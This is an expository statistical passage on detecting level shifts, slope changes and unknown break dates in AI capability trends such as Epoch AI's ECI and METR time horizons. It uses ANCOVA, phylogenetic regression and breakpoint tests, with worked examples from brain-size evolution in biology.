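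Other researchers infer relationships from the models themselves. *PhyloLM* (2024) measured distances between models from their outputs and correctly reconstructed the known relationships among five models in the Mistral family. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) found a looser match for image generators, with a correlation of 0.46 between inferred distances and distances on the documented tree. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that similarity to the original model falls with every round of fine-tuning, whether or not the new data come from the same domain. The number of rounds could therefore serve as a rough branch length.

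These methods are hard to apply to frontier models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model has exactly one parent and that no intermediate model is missing from the data. But some models have several parents, for example when a developer merges the weights of two models or distils a rival's model, and frontier developers rarely publish their intermediate models.

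### Correlated errors between models

Even without a family tree, researchers can check whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%.

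Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points in the smaller group and 7 in the larger. But company labels missed much of the similarity, because accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the pattern, because two good models will agree on an answer that is right but marked wrong.

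*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions about future events. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how much structure two models' responses share by measuring how well they compress together, using open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks. Pairs whose responses shared less structure had somewhat fewer wrong answers in common on all ten groups of benchmarks. The average correlation between difference in structure and shared wrong answers was −0.22 after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning.

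The study's 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. Tieman and Markou therefore estimated their uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs.

A forecaster shouldn't put these correlations straight into V, because V has to describe whether two models' scores depart from the trend together. Two models can miss exactly the same questions and both lie on the trend line. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard questions, shared errors lower both scores and partly cancel when the forecaster compares the two models. Shared mistakes are still evidence that the models are related.

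### What dependence does to an AI trend

The effect of shared ancestry on a slope's standard error depends on the order of releases. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to twelve models, released one per quarter, from three families of four. Within a family, the models' departures from the trend have a correlation of 0.5. If each family's releases end before the next family's begin, the true standard error of the ordinary slope is 51% larger than the usual formula gives. A test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate would then have an actual rate of about 20%, even if the forecaster knew the exact amount of scatter. If releases alternate among the families in a fixed order, the true standard error is 22% smaller than the formula gives, because each family covers nearly the whole period and its shared departure largely cancels out of the slope.

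Successive records can also be correlated in time, even when they come from different companies. A new training method may raise the scores of several models in a row before rivals find the next one, and models released around the same time often have scores on the same benchmarks. If neighbouring records have a correlation of 0.5, and this halves with each further step, the thirteen records on Epoch AI's line for reasoning models provide only as much information about the average height of the trend as five independent records would.

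Forecasters can allow for dependence in several ways. Clustered standard errors keep the ordinary slope but calculate its uncertainty from each family's combined residuals. Family-level effects give each family its own level. A block bootstrap refits the line many times after reshuffling whole runs of neighbouring residuals, which preserves correlations within each run. A forecaster with an explicit similarity matrix can use it to fill in V directly and then apply generalized least squares.

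| Method | Dependence it allows for | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard errors | Any pattern within a family, none between families | Many families, preferably dozens |
| Family-level effects | A shared departure for the whole family | Several models per family, with overlapping dates |
| Block bootstrap | Correlation between neighbours in time | A record much longer than one block |
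| Similarity matrix | Links of any strength between any two models | A defensible correlation for every pair |

Clustering standard errors by company is a poor choice for frontier models, because three or four companies set most of the records. With so few clusters, the calculated uncertainty is unreliable and usually too small. A block bootstrap has a similar problem, because twelve residuals split into blocks of four give only three blocks, which can be drawn in just 27 ways.

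Family-level effects work with fewer models, but they treat all members of a family as equally close. If each family's level is unconstrained, the slope also leaves out any gain from starting a new family. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the first weakness in linguistics. Effects for whole language families capture only part of how languages are related, so linguists increasingly use full trees. Many of those trees rely on related words, which can't connect separate families. Similarly, a fine-tuning tree can't show what two companies' base models have in common.

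An explicit correlation matrix can include models with several parents and links between companies. A forecaster might choose a correlation of 0.6 for two versions of one model, 0.3 for other models from the same company, and 0.1 for rivals released in the same quarter. These correlations have to be consistent with each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C can't be uncorrelated. The chosen values are largely guesses, since thirteen models are too few to estimate them well.

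For a short AI record, the most practical approach is to fit the line with several plausible matrices, from no correlation to strong correlation, and then refit it leaving out one company at a time. Some conclusions will hold up easily under these checks. Epoch AI's slopes of 6 and 14 points a year differ by 8 points. If the ordinary standard error of that difference were 2 points, and dependence among the data points raised it to 3, the difference would still be 2.7 standard errors. A difference of 4 points would fall from 2 standard errors to 1.3, too little to rule out chance.

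## Testing a level shift against a slope change between known groups

Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) tests whether two groups' trend lines differ in level, slope or both. The analyst has to know the groups beforehand. Reasoning and non-reasoning models qualify because a model's group depends on its training, not its score.

### Three nested models

Let G be 0 for a non-reasoning model and 1 for a reasoning model. The fullest description of the two trends is

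score = c + b·t + J·G + h·G·t

Non-reasoning models follow the line c + b·t, and reasoning models follow (c + J) + (b + h)·t. J is the gap between the lines at t = 0, and h is the difference in slope.

| Model | Restriction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One line | J = 0 and h = 0 | No difference between the groups |
| Parallel lines | h = 0 | A level shift |
| Separate lines | None | A slope change, with or without a level shift |

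Statisticians call these models nested, because each is a special case of the one below it. Adding a parameter can therefore never make the fit worse. The residual sum of squares (RSS), which adds up the squared vertical distances from the points to their lines, falls at least a little even if the new parameter is useless. An F-test compares that fall with the scatter that remains:

F = (fall in RSS / parameters added) / (RSS of the fuller model / its degrees of freedom)

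The degrees of freedom are the number of data points minus the number of parameters. Adding a useless parameter gives an F of about 1 on average. With one useless parameter added and 19 degrees of freedom, F exceeds 4.4 only 5% of the time. When only one parameter is added, F also equals (estimate / standard error)² for that parameter.

Biologists usually start with the fullest model and simplify it. *Leaf Morphology, Taxonomy and Geometric Morphometrics*, a guide for beginners, describes testing the slopes first. If they don't differ significantly, the analyst drops h, fits parallel lines and tests the levels. If the levels don't differ significantly either, one line is enough. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* applied the same approach to many groups of reptiles, birds and mammals, merging groups whenever separate lines did not fit significantly better.

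### Why the slopes come first

The gap between the lines at time t is J + h·t, where h is the difference in slopes and J is the gap at t = 0. If the slopes are equal, the gap is J at every date. Otherwise the groups have no single difference in level, and J depends on which date the analyst chose as zero. Choosing a different date changes J, and can change its sign, even though the lines stay the same. *On tests of treatment-covariate interactions* therefore describes equal slopes as the most crucial assumption of ordinary ANCOVA.

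Elliot and Crespi (2008), in *Placental invasiveness and brain–body allometry in eutherian mammals*, give an example where the choice of zero matters a great deal. In some mammals, such as monkeys and most rodents, the mother's blood directly bathes the placenta, while in others, such as cattle and whales, several layers of tissue separate her blood from the fetus. They plotted the growth rate of litters before birth, excluding the brain, against the mother's mass on logarithmic axes. The fitted line had an intercept of −1.094 and a slope of 0.415 for direct-contact placentas, and an intercept of −3.018 and a slope of 0.840 for layered ones.

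| Mother's mass | Growth with direct-contact placentas, relative to layered ones |
|---|---|
| 1 g (the intercept) | 84 times |
| 100 g | 12 times |
| 10 kg | 1.7 times |
| 1,000 kg | 0.24 times |

The enormous advantage that the intercepts suggest for direct contact applies at a mass of one gram, and no mammal is that small. With these coefficients, the lines cross at about 34 kg. Elliot and Crespi write that litters with direct-contact placentas grow more slowly in all but the smallest species, but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures.

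When slopes differ, the analyst can compare the groups at a few chosen sizes or dates, or use the Johnson–Neyman method to find the full range where the gap is statistically significant. *A path to gigantism*, a study of limb bones in sauropod dinosaurs and their relatives, tested levels at the smallest size in its sample instead of at the origin. For AI models, a sensible choice is a date when both groups existed.

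A non-significant slope test does not prove that the slopes are equal. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* compared neighbouring groups in primate brain-lag data and found no significant overall difference in slope (p = 0.18) but a clear difference in level (p = 0.0008). Each comparison had only 7 to 13 degrees of freedom, so it could have missed a fairly large difference in slope. One row of the published table appears to have the slope and level tests swapped, because it reports a significant difference between two identical slopes. The combined result for levels matches the table once those two tests are swapped back. The level result means little if the analyst chose the groups by looking at the plot.

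Researchers can also disagree about whether the same groups differ in level or slope. Biologists had described the difference in brain size between haplorhines (tarsiers, monkeys and apes) and strepsirrhines (lemurs and their relatives) as a level shift. Elliot and Crespi instead found different slopes, 0.78 for haplorhines and 0.65 for strepsirrhines (p = 0.01), although the evidence was weaker when they used independent contrasts (p = 0.048). They used only female body mass, and suspect that earlier studies flattened the haplorhine line by including males, which are much heavier than females in many haplorhine species.

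*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* later favoured a model with level shifts alone, and a slope of 0.56 for all primates, over one with shifts in both level and slope. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model accounts for the data than another, was 9.7. That study had more species and allowed for measurement error, but it averaged males and females. If Elliot and Crespi are right about males, averaging the sexes could have hidden a difference in slope, so the question remains open.

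A curved relationship can also look like a difference in slope if the groups cover different ranges. Species with layered placentas are much larger on average, and Venditti and colleagues' curve for mammals is flatter at large sizes. Elliot and Crespi checked for an effect of size by repeating the test on 220 species between 100 g and 6 kg. The slopes still differed, at 0.99 for direct-contact placentas, 0.71 for an intermediate type and 0.63 for layered ones. AI forecasters can hardly make this check, because Epoch AI's two lines overlap for less than six months.

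### The phylogenetic version

In *Testing species' deviation from allometric predictions using the phylogenetic regression*, Jeroen Smaers and F. James Rohlf showed how to adjust the test for related species by running it within phylogenetic regression. The analyst adds two columns to the matrix X in the generalized least squares formula, one for G and one for G multiplied by body size. V still allows for shared ancestry, so the F-test compares weighted sums of squares.

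Smaers and Rohlf demonstrated the method on data from 19 primate species, comparing the size of the prefrontal cortex with that of the primary visual cortex and of the frontal motor areas. In a 2017 study, Smaers and colleagues used the results again and argued that researchers who had found a human prefrontal cortex of the expected size had not tested for differences in level before interpreting the slope. The objection is fair, because a single steep line can hide a level shift.

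The method works even when a group has only one species, such as humans. The column for G then lets the model fit the human value exactly, so only the other species determine the slope. The test is equivalent to checking whether humans fall outside the prediction interval from the other species. However, a single species can't show whether its group has a different level or a different slope, as *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* points out for the aye-aye, an unusual lemur. Similarly, a forecaster can't tell a level shift from a slope change with only one new AI model.

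Larger groups allow both tests. *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals* (Smaers, Turner and colleagues, 2018) compared the outer parts of the cerebellum with its middle. It found three levels, with apes, toothed whales, and seals and their relatives on the highest. None of the three slope comparisons was significant (p = 0.37 to 0.93), while the levels differed strongly (F = 28.8, p < 0.001). But the researchers had found the groups by searching the same data for shifts, so the p-value for the levels is too small. The slope result is more convincing, because they searched for changes in average value, not in slope.

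Some researchers use the test to decide which line to measure residuals from. *Neural Correlates of Vocal Repertoire in Primates* measured them from the ancestral group's line if several lines fitted significantly better than one. Repeating the analysis with a single line gave similar results.

### The test on Epoch AI's 23 models

The test uses the 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning models on Epoch AI's September 2026 trend lines. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5, released on February 27, 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven it lists by name, and every later model as reasoning. The groups therefore don't depend on the scores, although the rule for later models is a simplification.

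Ordinary least squares gives these results for the three nested models.

| Model | Parameters | RSS |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 292.1 |
| Parallel lines | 3 | 144.5 |
| Separate lines | 4 | 47.8 |

The slopes come first. Letting them differ reduces the RSS by 96.7 and leaves 47.8 with 19 degrees of freedom, so

F = 96.7 / (47.8 / 19) = 38.4

This is far above the 5% threshold of 4.4. The non-reasoning line rises by 6.4 points a year and the reasoning line by 14.2, a difference of 7.8 points a year (standard error about 1.3, 95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.4).

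An analyst who skipped this step and compared parallel lines with one line would get an F of 20.4 and report a level shift of 7.6 points. Both lines would have a slope of 10.5, which is too steep for the non-reasoning models and too shallow for the reasoning models. The 7.6 points would be a single figure for a gap that changes with the date.

With separate lines, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and 8.3 points above it when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Extended back to January 2023, the reasoning line is 8.5 points below the other. The gap is significantly positive from about June 2024 and significantly negative before about July 2023, by the Johnson–Neyman method. No reasoning models existed on either date, so only the period from September 2024 to February 2025 compares two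 kinds of model that developers were releasing.

The first of those dates is the best for measuring the level shift, because a steeper slope has not yet had time to widen the gap. The gap there is 4.7 points with a standard error of 1.1, so it is about four standard errors from zero. If the ordinary standard errors are right, there was therefore both a level shift and a slope change.

Pairs of related models give a rough check on the gap between the lines. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, 6.6 points more than the non-reasoning V3. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only 1.0 point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the month before. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day, and the one that reasons at length scored 5.7 points more. The DeepSeek and Qwen differences are close to the gap, but reasoning training does not add the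 same amount to every model, as the Gemini pair illustrates.

### Dropping GPT-4

The earliest non-reasoning model on the line is GPT-4, released in March 2023. The next one, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later, and the other eight followed within twelve months of that. Because GPT-4 is so far from the rest, it has a strong influence on the slope. Statisticians measure this with leverage, which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4's leverage is 0.68, compared with an average of 0.2 for a line fitted to ten points.

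| Quantity | All 23 models | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning slope | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Reasoning slope | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Difference in slope (standard error) | 7.8 (1.3) | 3.4 (1.05) |
| Slope ratio | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| F for separate slopes | 38.4 | 10.6 |
| Gap on September 12, 2024 (standard error) | 4.7 (1.1) | 4.9 (0.7) |
| Gap on February 27, 2025 (standard error) | 8.3 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) |

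Without GPT-4, the difference in slope is less than half as large, though still significant (p = 0.004). The gap in September 2024 hardly changes, because the other nine models were released both before and after that date and keep the fitted line close to its original position there. Including GPT-4 therefore has little effect on the evidence for a level shift but a large effect on the estimated size of the slope change. A slope ratio of 2.2 means that progress became more than twice as fast, and a ratio of 1.3 means that it became about a third faster.

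No other single model affects the results nearly as much. The non-reasoning slope stays between 5.8 and 6.4 points a year when any one of the other nine non-reasoning models is dropped, and the reasoning slope stays between 13.8 and 14.6 when any one of the 13 reasoning models is dropped. Dropping o1-mini, the earliest reasoning model on the line, raises the September 2024 gap only from 4.7 to 5.1 points.

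The level shift is less certain when expressed as time saved, which is the gap divided by the old slope. A gap of 4.7 points at 6.4 points a year is about nine months. Excluding GPT-4 changes the gap to 4.9 points and the old slope to 10.8 points a year, which reduces the time saved to about five and a half months.

Without GPT-4 in the data, the single line rises by 16.4 points a year, faster than either group's own line, because the reasoning models came out later and score higher. A forecaster who fitted only that line would mistake part of the level shift for slope and overestimate how fast each group improves.

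GPT-4's score is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Each point added to that score lowers the non-reasoning slope by 0.44 points a year, so the slope would be 8.8 at the bottom of the interval and 4.7 at the top. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9. Epoch AI left it off the line because it set no record, but using it in place of the March version would give a slope of 9.4, a difference of 4.8 from the reasoning slope.

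### Whether GPT-4 belongs on the line

Epoch AI starts the line at GPT-4 because it judges GPT-4 to be the first true frontier model in its standard dataset. In earlier work it had extended the index to models from before 2023, but it chose not to here because it wanted to use the current scores directly. Both choices are reasonable, and Epoch AI made them for reasons other than their effect on the slope.

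There are good arguments for keeping GPT-4. It was the best model of its time, and it is the only evidence on the line about progress during 2023. It kept the top score for almost a year, which Epoch AI's newsletter of July 8, 2026 calls a record run, and Claude 3 Opus then passed it by only 0.3 points. A forecaster who removes GPT-4 because it doesn't fit the other models discards a real period of slow progress at the frontier.

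On the other hand, GPT-4 clearly doesn't lie on the other nine models' line. Those models scatter around it by only about half a point, while GPT-4 is 9.9 points above the line extended back to March 2023. Measurement error alone can't easily explain this gap, since even the bottom of GPT-4's interval is 4.5 points above the extended line. A single line through all ten models fits poorly because it averages a nearly flat year and a steep one.

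OpenAI may have been unusually far ahead in 2023. The best model from any other company that year, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored 121.1 in August, close to the 120.6 that the line through the nine later models gives for that date. But no other model from outside OpenAI beat that score until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so progress outside OpenAI was not steady either. Alternatively, progress may have sped up for all kinds of model in early 2024, before the first reasoning models. A straight line for each group can't represent such a change.

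Later non-reasoning models could help to choose between the two slopes. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025 without a reasoning mode, scored 140.6, more than any model on the non-reasoning line. The line through all ten models gives 137.9 for that date and the line without GPT-4 gives 141.3, so the result slightly favours the steeper line. The leading companies had mostly turned to reasoning models by then, so Kimi K2 may understate what a non-reasoning model could have achieved. Adding it would change the slopes only to 7.0 with GPT-4 and 10.4 without.

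Older data could help too, if the scores were more reliable. Epoch AI used scores going back to December 2021 and estimated a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024, but it urged caution about scores from before 2023. For now, a forecaster should report the slope change both with and without GPT-4. The choice between them also depends on the purpose, because the estimate with GPT-4 compares reasoning models with the frontier's average pace over two years, while the estimate without it compares them with the pace of non-reasoning models during the second of those years.

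To get its published interval for each slope, Epoch AI refitted the lines to 500 versions of the scores, each estimated from resampled data, and took the middle 90% of the slopes. These intervals allow for uncertainty in the scores but not for the choice of which model comes first, because GPT-4 is on the non-reasoning line in every refit.

### What dependence does to the standard errors

The F-tests assume that the 23 departures from the lines are independent, but those of successive AI records may not be. Lavin and colleagues (2008) warned that ignoring such dependence among species can lead biologists to claim significance too often and to estimate slopes less precisely than they could.

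Suppose again that neighbouring records on the same line have a correlation of 0.5, halving with each further step, and that the two lines are independent. The ordinary standard errors are then too small for two reasons. The slopes and levels are less certain because neighbouring models partly repeat the same information. The scatter around the lines also looks smaller than it is, because each line is pulled towards runs of models that are all high or all low. The table combines the two effects.

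| Estimate | Ordinary standard error | Standard error with dependence | Estimate divided by the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope difference, all models: 7.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Slope difference, without GPT-4: 3.4 | 1.05 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| September 2024 gap, all models: 4.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| September 2024 gap, without GPT-4: 4.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

With GPT-4 on the line, the slope change is still clearly different from zero after this adjustment. Without GPT-4, the slope change is about two standard errors from zero, which is borderline, and the true uncertainty is larger because the strength of the correlation is a guess. The level shift remains at least 2.5 standard errors from zero in both cases.

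Dependence between the two lines could work in the other direction. If a fault in the benchmarks raised the scores of all models released in late 2024, it would raise both lines, and its effect on the gap between them would partly cancel out. Its effect on the slope difference would not cancel out in the same way, because most of the reasoning models came out after the last non-reasoning one.

The F-test also assumes that models scatter equally around both lines, which they don't. With GPT-4 included, the typical scatter is 2.0 points for non-reasoning models and 1.2 for reasoning models. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning figure falls to 0.5. If the scatter is estimated separately for each line, the standard error of the slope difference is still 1.3 with GPT-4 but falls to 0.8 without it. This makes the smaller slope change look more certain, but the 0.5 comes from nine records released within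 a year, several of them successive versions from the same companies. They may fit the line closely partly because they are similar, so it would be unwise to rely on the lower standard error.

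## Searching for a break whose date is unknown

An analyst who doesn't know when a trend changed, or which species follow a separate line, has to use the same data to find the break and to test it. Trying many dates, like trying many reference classes, raises the chance of a false alarm well above the nominal 5%.

### The largest-F test

In 1960, the economist Richard Quandt proposed a way to search for a break whose date is unknown. The analyst fits a broken line at every candidate date, calculates F for each, and keeps the largest value. Ordinary F tables don't apply to the largest of many values, and Donald Andrews published suitable thresholds only in 1993. Analysts usually leave out candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the record, because a line through two or three points can match noise closely.

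| Coefficients that may change | 5% threshold, date named beforehand | 10% threshold, date found by search | 5% threshold, date found by search | 1% threshold, date found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (the slope) | 3.8 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| Two (level and slope) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

These thresholds apply to large samples and predictors without a trend. A short AI record plotted against time meets neither condition, so a forecaster should simulate the threshold instead. The forecaster creates thousands of artificial records with the real release dates, a straight trend and realistic scatter, then runs the whole search on each. The 5% threshold is the value that the largest F from each search exceeds in one record out of twenty. This works for any search, provided the simulation repeats every choice the forecaster made on the real data.

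Searching also tends to exaggerate the estimated change in slope, even when the break is real, because it picks the date at which the two sides look most different, and part of that difference is noise.

### More than one break

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that leave the smallest total residual sum of squares (RSS). The analyst then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, stopping when the F statistic for another break falls below its threshold. The threshold rises at each step. When one coefficient can change, it is about 8.6 for the first break, 10.1 for the second and 11.1 for the third.

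AI forecasters may soon need to search for more than one break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that current progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That would be a second break, in addition to any in 2024. But each extra break leaves fewer models on each segment, and fitting three lines to 18 records would leave an average of six models per line.

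Many analysts choose the number of breaks with an information criterion instead of a test. The two most common are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

where n is the number of data points and k the number of fitted parameters. A lower value is better. An extra break always reduces the RSS, and the second term is the penalty for it. BIC has the heavier penalty once there are eight or more data points. Neither formula directly counts how many possible dates the analyst tried, which matters even more when the search covers a family tree.

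### Searching a tree for shifts

A tree of 100 species can have 198 branches, and a shift could have happened on any of them. Biologists use several programs to search for the branches where shifts happened. Most use a model in which a trait changes at random but is also pulled towards an optimum, and a shift on a branch changes the optimum for all the species descended from it.

- SURFACE starts with one optimum for the whole tree. It adds whichever shift most improves a version of AIC, repeats this until no shift helps, and then tries merging groups with similar optima.
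- l1ou treats a shift on each branch as a possible predictor in a regression. It uses the lasso, a method that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and then picks the number of shifts with an information criterion.
- bayou adds, removes and moves shifts at random, spending more time on arrangements that explain the data well. The result is a probability for a shift on each branch. It can also look for changes in slope.

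The statisticians Lam Si Tung Ho and Cécile Ané showed in 2014 that AIC and BIC tend to select too many shifts in searches like these. BIC's penalty accounts for estimating the size of each shift, but not enough for choosing which branch to put it on. *Detecting adaptive evolution in phylogenetic comparative analysis using the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model* (2015) cites their work in warning that inferences become less reliable as analysts consider more models, and that information criteria only partly solve the problem.

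The number of shifts a search finds can depend heavily on the criterion. *Detection of evolutionary shifts in variance under an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model* (2023) compared several methods on one flower dataset. The program l1ou found 11 shifts in the optimum with BIC, but only two with a version of BIC designed for phylogenetic trees. Two other programs, PhylogeneticEM and PCMFit, found none. A method that also allows the variance to shift found two shifts in the optimum and three in the variance. One of the variance shifts was in a group where l1ou with BIC had placed two shifts in the optimum. An analyst who looks for only one kind of change may therefore mistake another kind for it.

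Nobody knows the true number of shifts in the flower data, so simulations are a better guide to which method is right. In *Evolutionary shift detection with ensemble variable selection* (2022), methods that used BIC were better at finding small shifts. Nearly every method found the large shifts, but the BIC methods also reported more false ones. Shifts were hardest to detect near the tips of the tree and easiest near the root. The most recent break in an AI trend is similarly hard to detect, because few models have come after it.

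Some arrangements of shifts are impossible to tell apart using living species alone. Suppose the root of a tree splits into two branches, and the species on the left have larger brains than those on the right. A rise on the left branch or a fall on the right branch could produce the same brain sizes in the living species. *Detection of adaptive shifts on phylogenies* (2015) deals with this by grouping all the arrangements that predict the same data and counting each group as one model. Fossils can sometimes settle the question, because they are evidence of what the ancestors were like.

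### Thirty lines through the mammals

The largest search of this kind on brain size covers 1,311 living and 107 extinct species from 21 orders. *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) divides them into 30 grades, each with its own line. Of the 29 shifts between grades, 16 changed the slope and the other 13 changed only the level.

The ancestral line has a slope of 0.51, and groups as different as sloths, squirrels, hares and tarsiers are still on it. Most of the early slope changes date from around 66 million years ago, when a mass extinction killed most of the dinosaurs, and all of those made the line steeper. Later changes went in both directions.

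| Group | Species | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral line | 130 | 0.51 | 0.47 to 0.55 |
| Bats, except Old World fruit bats | 217 | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Carnivorans, except bears and seals | 178 | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Seals and their relatives | 32 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.39 |
| Great apes | 7 | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Humans and extinct relatives | 11 | 1.10 | 0.74 to 1.46 |

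Doubling body mass goes with a brain 17% larger on the great-ape line and more than twice as large on the human line. If these slopes are right, a residual from one common line can be misleading. Seals look small-brained partly because they are large animals on a shallow line. Smaers and colleagues attribute that line mostly to selection for a wide range of body sizes, not for small brains.

Smaers and colleagues searched with the same kind of method as bayou, running ten separate chains of two million steps each and allowing at most one shift per branch. Before the search, they set the expected share of branches with a shift at 2.5% and the maximum at 5%. A tree of 1,418 species has up to about 2,800 branches, so these settings correspond to about 70 expected shifts and a limit of 140.

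They then looked for further changes in level within each grade, in case the search had missed any shifts, and found none. To remove false shifts, they ran phylogenetic ANCOVA on the grades and reported only the shifts that it confirmed. Overall, the test strongly supported the 30 grades (F = 29.0, p < 0.001).

This second check is weaker than it looks, because the shifts were located using the same species. Twenty-nine shifts can be placed on 2,800 branches in roughly 10^69 ways. A search that picks one of the best placements will usually find groups that look different, and an ordinary p-value doesn't allow for that. Smaers and colleagues call the ANCOVA conservative because it assumes a simpler evolutionary process with fewer parameters. That makes it a reasonable check on the evolutionary model, but it doesn't correct for the search. A better check would be to simulate brain sizes on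 the same tree with a single line, run both stages, and count how many grades survive.

Some of the 30 grades are therefore much better supported than others. Bats have 217 species and a narrow interval well clear of the ancestral slope, so their line is unlikely to be due to chance. The great apes have only seven species, and the aye-aye and pangolin grades have one each. The human line also mixes early, small-brained species with later, large-brained ones, so its slope may partly reflect change over time. Venditti and colleagues would explain many of the slope differences with a single curve for all mammals.

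The results may also depend on how many shifts the analyst sets the program to expect. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* used bayou with a prior expectation of shifts on 2% of branches, and ran at least four chains of ten million steps from different starting points. If several chains find the same shifts, the search has probably not got stuck, but their agreement doesn't test the effect of the prior expectation because they all share it. An analyst can test that effect by repeating the search with a different expectation, such as five shifts.

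### Epoch AI's search of the ECI

In December 2025 Epoch AI searched for a bend in the ECI, using the 17 models that had set a record since December 2021. For each of 5,000 candidate dates, it fitted two lines that met at that date. The date with the smallest RSS was April 8, 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

The broken line had a lower AIC than a single straight line (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). Epoch AI converts the BIC figures into a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break. A forecaster who had thought the straight line four times as likely as the broken one would then think the broken line 1.4 times as likely as the straight one.

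Although Epoch AI didn't run a largest-F test, its published scores give an F of about 10 for the April 2024 bend. The p-value would be 0.007 if that date had been chosen in advance, but it is about 0.04 after allowing for the search. The next table gives the chance that each of four rules would find a bend in a straight trend with the same 17 release dates.

| Rule for accepting a bend | Largest F must exceed | Chance of a false bend |
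|---|---|---|
| Lower AIC | 3.7 | Up to 33% |
| Ordinary 5% F-test | 4.6 | Up to 23% |
| Lower BIC | 5.5 | Up to 17% |
| 5% largest-F test | 9.4 | 5% |

The percentages are upper limits from Hotelling's tube method, a geometric formula that assumes the models' deviations from the trend are independent. A forecaster who relied on BIC could therefore report a false break about one time in six. Epoch AI's bend narrowly passes the strictest rule, and might not pass if successive records are correlated.

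Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records. The broken line had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but it is only weak evidence against a false alarm. If noise in the original scores caused the bend, most of the resamples would contain the same noise.

The data are weakest at the beginning. The first model in any dataset is automatically a record, and here it was DeepMind's Gopher, at 104. By March 2022 there had been three more records, the last of them GPT-3.5 at 119. That 15-point rise in just over three months reflects where the data start more than how fast AI was improving. The scores are also rough, with a 90% interval for Gopher from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says that leaving out the scores from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. But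 without them, GPT-4 is the only record before February 2024, so a straight line for the earlier period depends mostly on one model.

### The faster growth of the time horizon

Growth in METR's time horizon also seems to have sped up. In the figures Epoch AI used, the record rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, doubling every 7.8 months. By November 2025 it had reached 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 4.0 months. The 289-minute estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20, but even two hours would mean a doubling time of about 6.5 months.

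The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks, between 2 and 30 minutes, doesn't explain this speed-up, because correcting for it would make the speed-up look larger. A given gain in ability should lengthen the horizon faster inside that range than outside it, but the record horizon was inside the range during the slower period and left it just before the faster one.

Researchers who searched for the date got different answers. Epoch AI put the break in October 2024 and the acceleration at 40%. One forum author placed it in February or March 2024, then refitted the line thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. Half of the fitted dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty was at the start of 2023 or earlier.

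A second forum author ran a largest-F test and found a break at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, where the doubling time fell from about eight months to about five. The largest F was 7.79, with a p-value of about 0.03, and there was no significant later break. This method was better than judging the plot by eye, but the result is hard to interpret.

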